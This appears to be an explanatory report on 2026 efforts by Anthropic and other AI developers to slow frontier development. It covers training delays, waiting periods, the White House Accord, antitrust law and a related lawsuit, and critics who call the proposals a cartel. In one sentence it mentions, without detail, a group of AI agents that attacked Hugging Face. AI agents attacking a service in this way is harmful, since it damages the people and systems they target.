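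The start dates of large training runs would show more about how firms respond, but companies rarely publish them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. There is some independent reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic told prospective investors about it in a document in October, before its shares went on sale, and a false statement there could have led to legal trouble.

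The six-week delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position, since it is nearly as long as the median lead between top models. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which should recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

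Anthropic's earlier delay of its Mythos model gives a rough idea of how much a developer can lose by holding back. Amodei said in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months, Tech Trenches reports. If he is right, competitors kept advancing while Anthropic waited, as the race models predict when one firm slows down alone. However, Amodei has an interest in saying that caution set his company back.

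Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety research is exempt. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out 69 days apart. If all work on one version had to wait for the previous one, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by a fifth. The actual effect is smaller because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

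Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after Amodei's announcement, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. As UA.News describes it, the proposal concerned future systems and did not include a delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

### Calls to slow down together

Employees had been asking for joint action since July. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", senior staff from several leading developers described intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although both would prefer to stop together.

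Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models.
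2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't say what his company would do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced. He suggested that Meta could act alone and pointed out that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

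Altman's promise is the clearest case of one developer matching another's precaution. He made it within a day, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, because letting evaluators in does not by itself slow a developer down.

Companies may copy such measures partly to attract staff. Amodei says that when new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi finds this plausible but notes that applicants have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for. The essay adds that Anthropic's success encourages competitors to build more powerful AI.

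President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It asks each company to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities during training and use
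- give an internal team the power to check its safety measures
- accept an independent outside auditor
- have a committee of its board oversee the process.

The accord is 308 words long, sets no deadlines or penalties, and consistently states what companies "should" do, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. AI Central argues that the leading developers already had all four measures in place. The accord set no limit on speed, although two of its signatories had called for a slower pace that month.

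### What competition law allows

Amodei warned in his essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between American competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. For others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits under the "rule of reason".

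Two developers can test each other's models and still decide separately what to release and when. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers such cooperation probably lawful under the rule of reason, as reported by Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). If the two developers promised not to train a larger model before June, each would give up an important commercial decision. The firm considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for that promise because the promise comes close to an agreement between rivals to produce less.

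The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of prosecution could discourage even useful safety work. One proposal is for the government to state in advance that it will judge honest safety research under the rule of reason.

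Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the new name for Musk's xAI) and Google on 18 September. They argue that Amodei's essay and the other executives' replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The court had not decided the case by 19 November.

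Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from the law. The evidence for an agreement looks thin, since the replies were short and the companies kept releasing models. But the case shows that publicly supporting a rival's proposal can lead to an antitrust lawsuit.

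*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, calls the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want to keep competitors out. The Justice Department's Stanley Woodward has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the department's antitrust division, says that genuine safety work needs no exemption.

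Kanter's answer covers shared tests and warnings better than speed. Mondaq suggests a 2014 government statement on sharing cyberattack information as a model, but says the statement would not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Companies might be able to slow down lawfully if they do so without an agreement, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The law would presumably struggle to reach them, as it does with sellers that independently keep prices high. However, the companies would need to know how far their rivals had got, and Mondaq advises companies to limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Evaluators who reported one developer's progress to another could therefore make restraint possible but also create a legal risk. A law that set the same limit for everyone would remove this problem, because companies would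 be complying with the law rather than making a deal.

### Who gains from a slower race

Amodei now wants such a law. In his November essay, he asks Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He also calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, which could lead a regulator to block a dangerous model's release.

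Many critics think such rules would mainly protect the companies proposing them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply. If the paperwork and audits cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of sales for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* adds that a power to block releases could keep out open models, and compares this to drug companies designing an approval process that their cheaper competitors cannot pass.

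In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but does not trust the company that is winning to set the rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

The money involved justifies some suspicion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. It has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. An evaluator that relies on that much income from the company it inspects has the same conflict of interest as the garages and credit-rating agencies that were lenient with paying customers.

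But a rule can benefit a large company and still reduce risk, so the critics' argument is stronger against particular rules than against all limits. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. Exempting companies below a certain size or computing budget would address much of the critics' objection, although a small company could still copy a dangerous model.

A waiting period would also be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground explosions, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. AI that improves itself is similarly hard to detect from outside, so enforcement would depend heavily on the evaluators inside each company.

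Amodei's proposed 60-day wait might even hurt the leader. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, the leader would have to wait while a competitor close behind continued at full speed. Sixty days is longer than the median lead of seven weeks, so the competitor could often catch up before the leader was allowed to use its new model for research. If the wait applied to every new model, all developers would lose the same amount of time and the leader would stay ahead.
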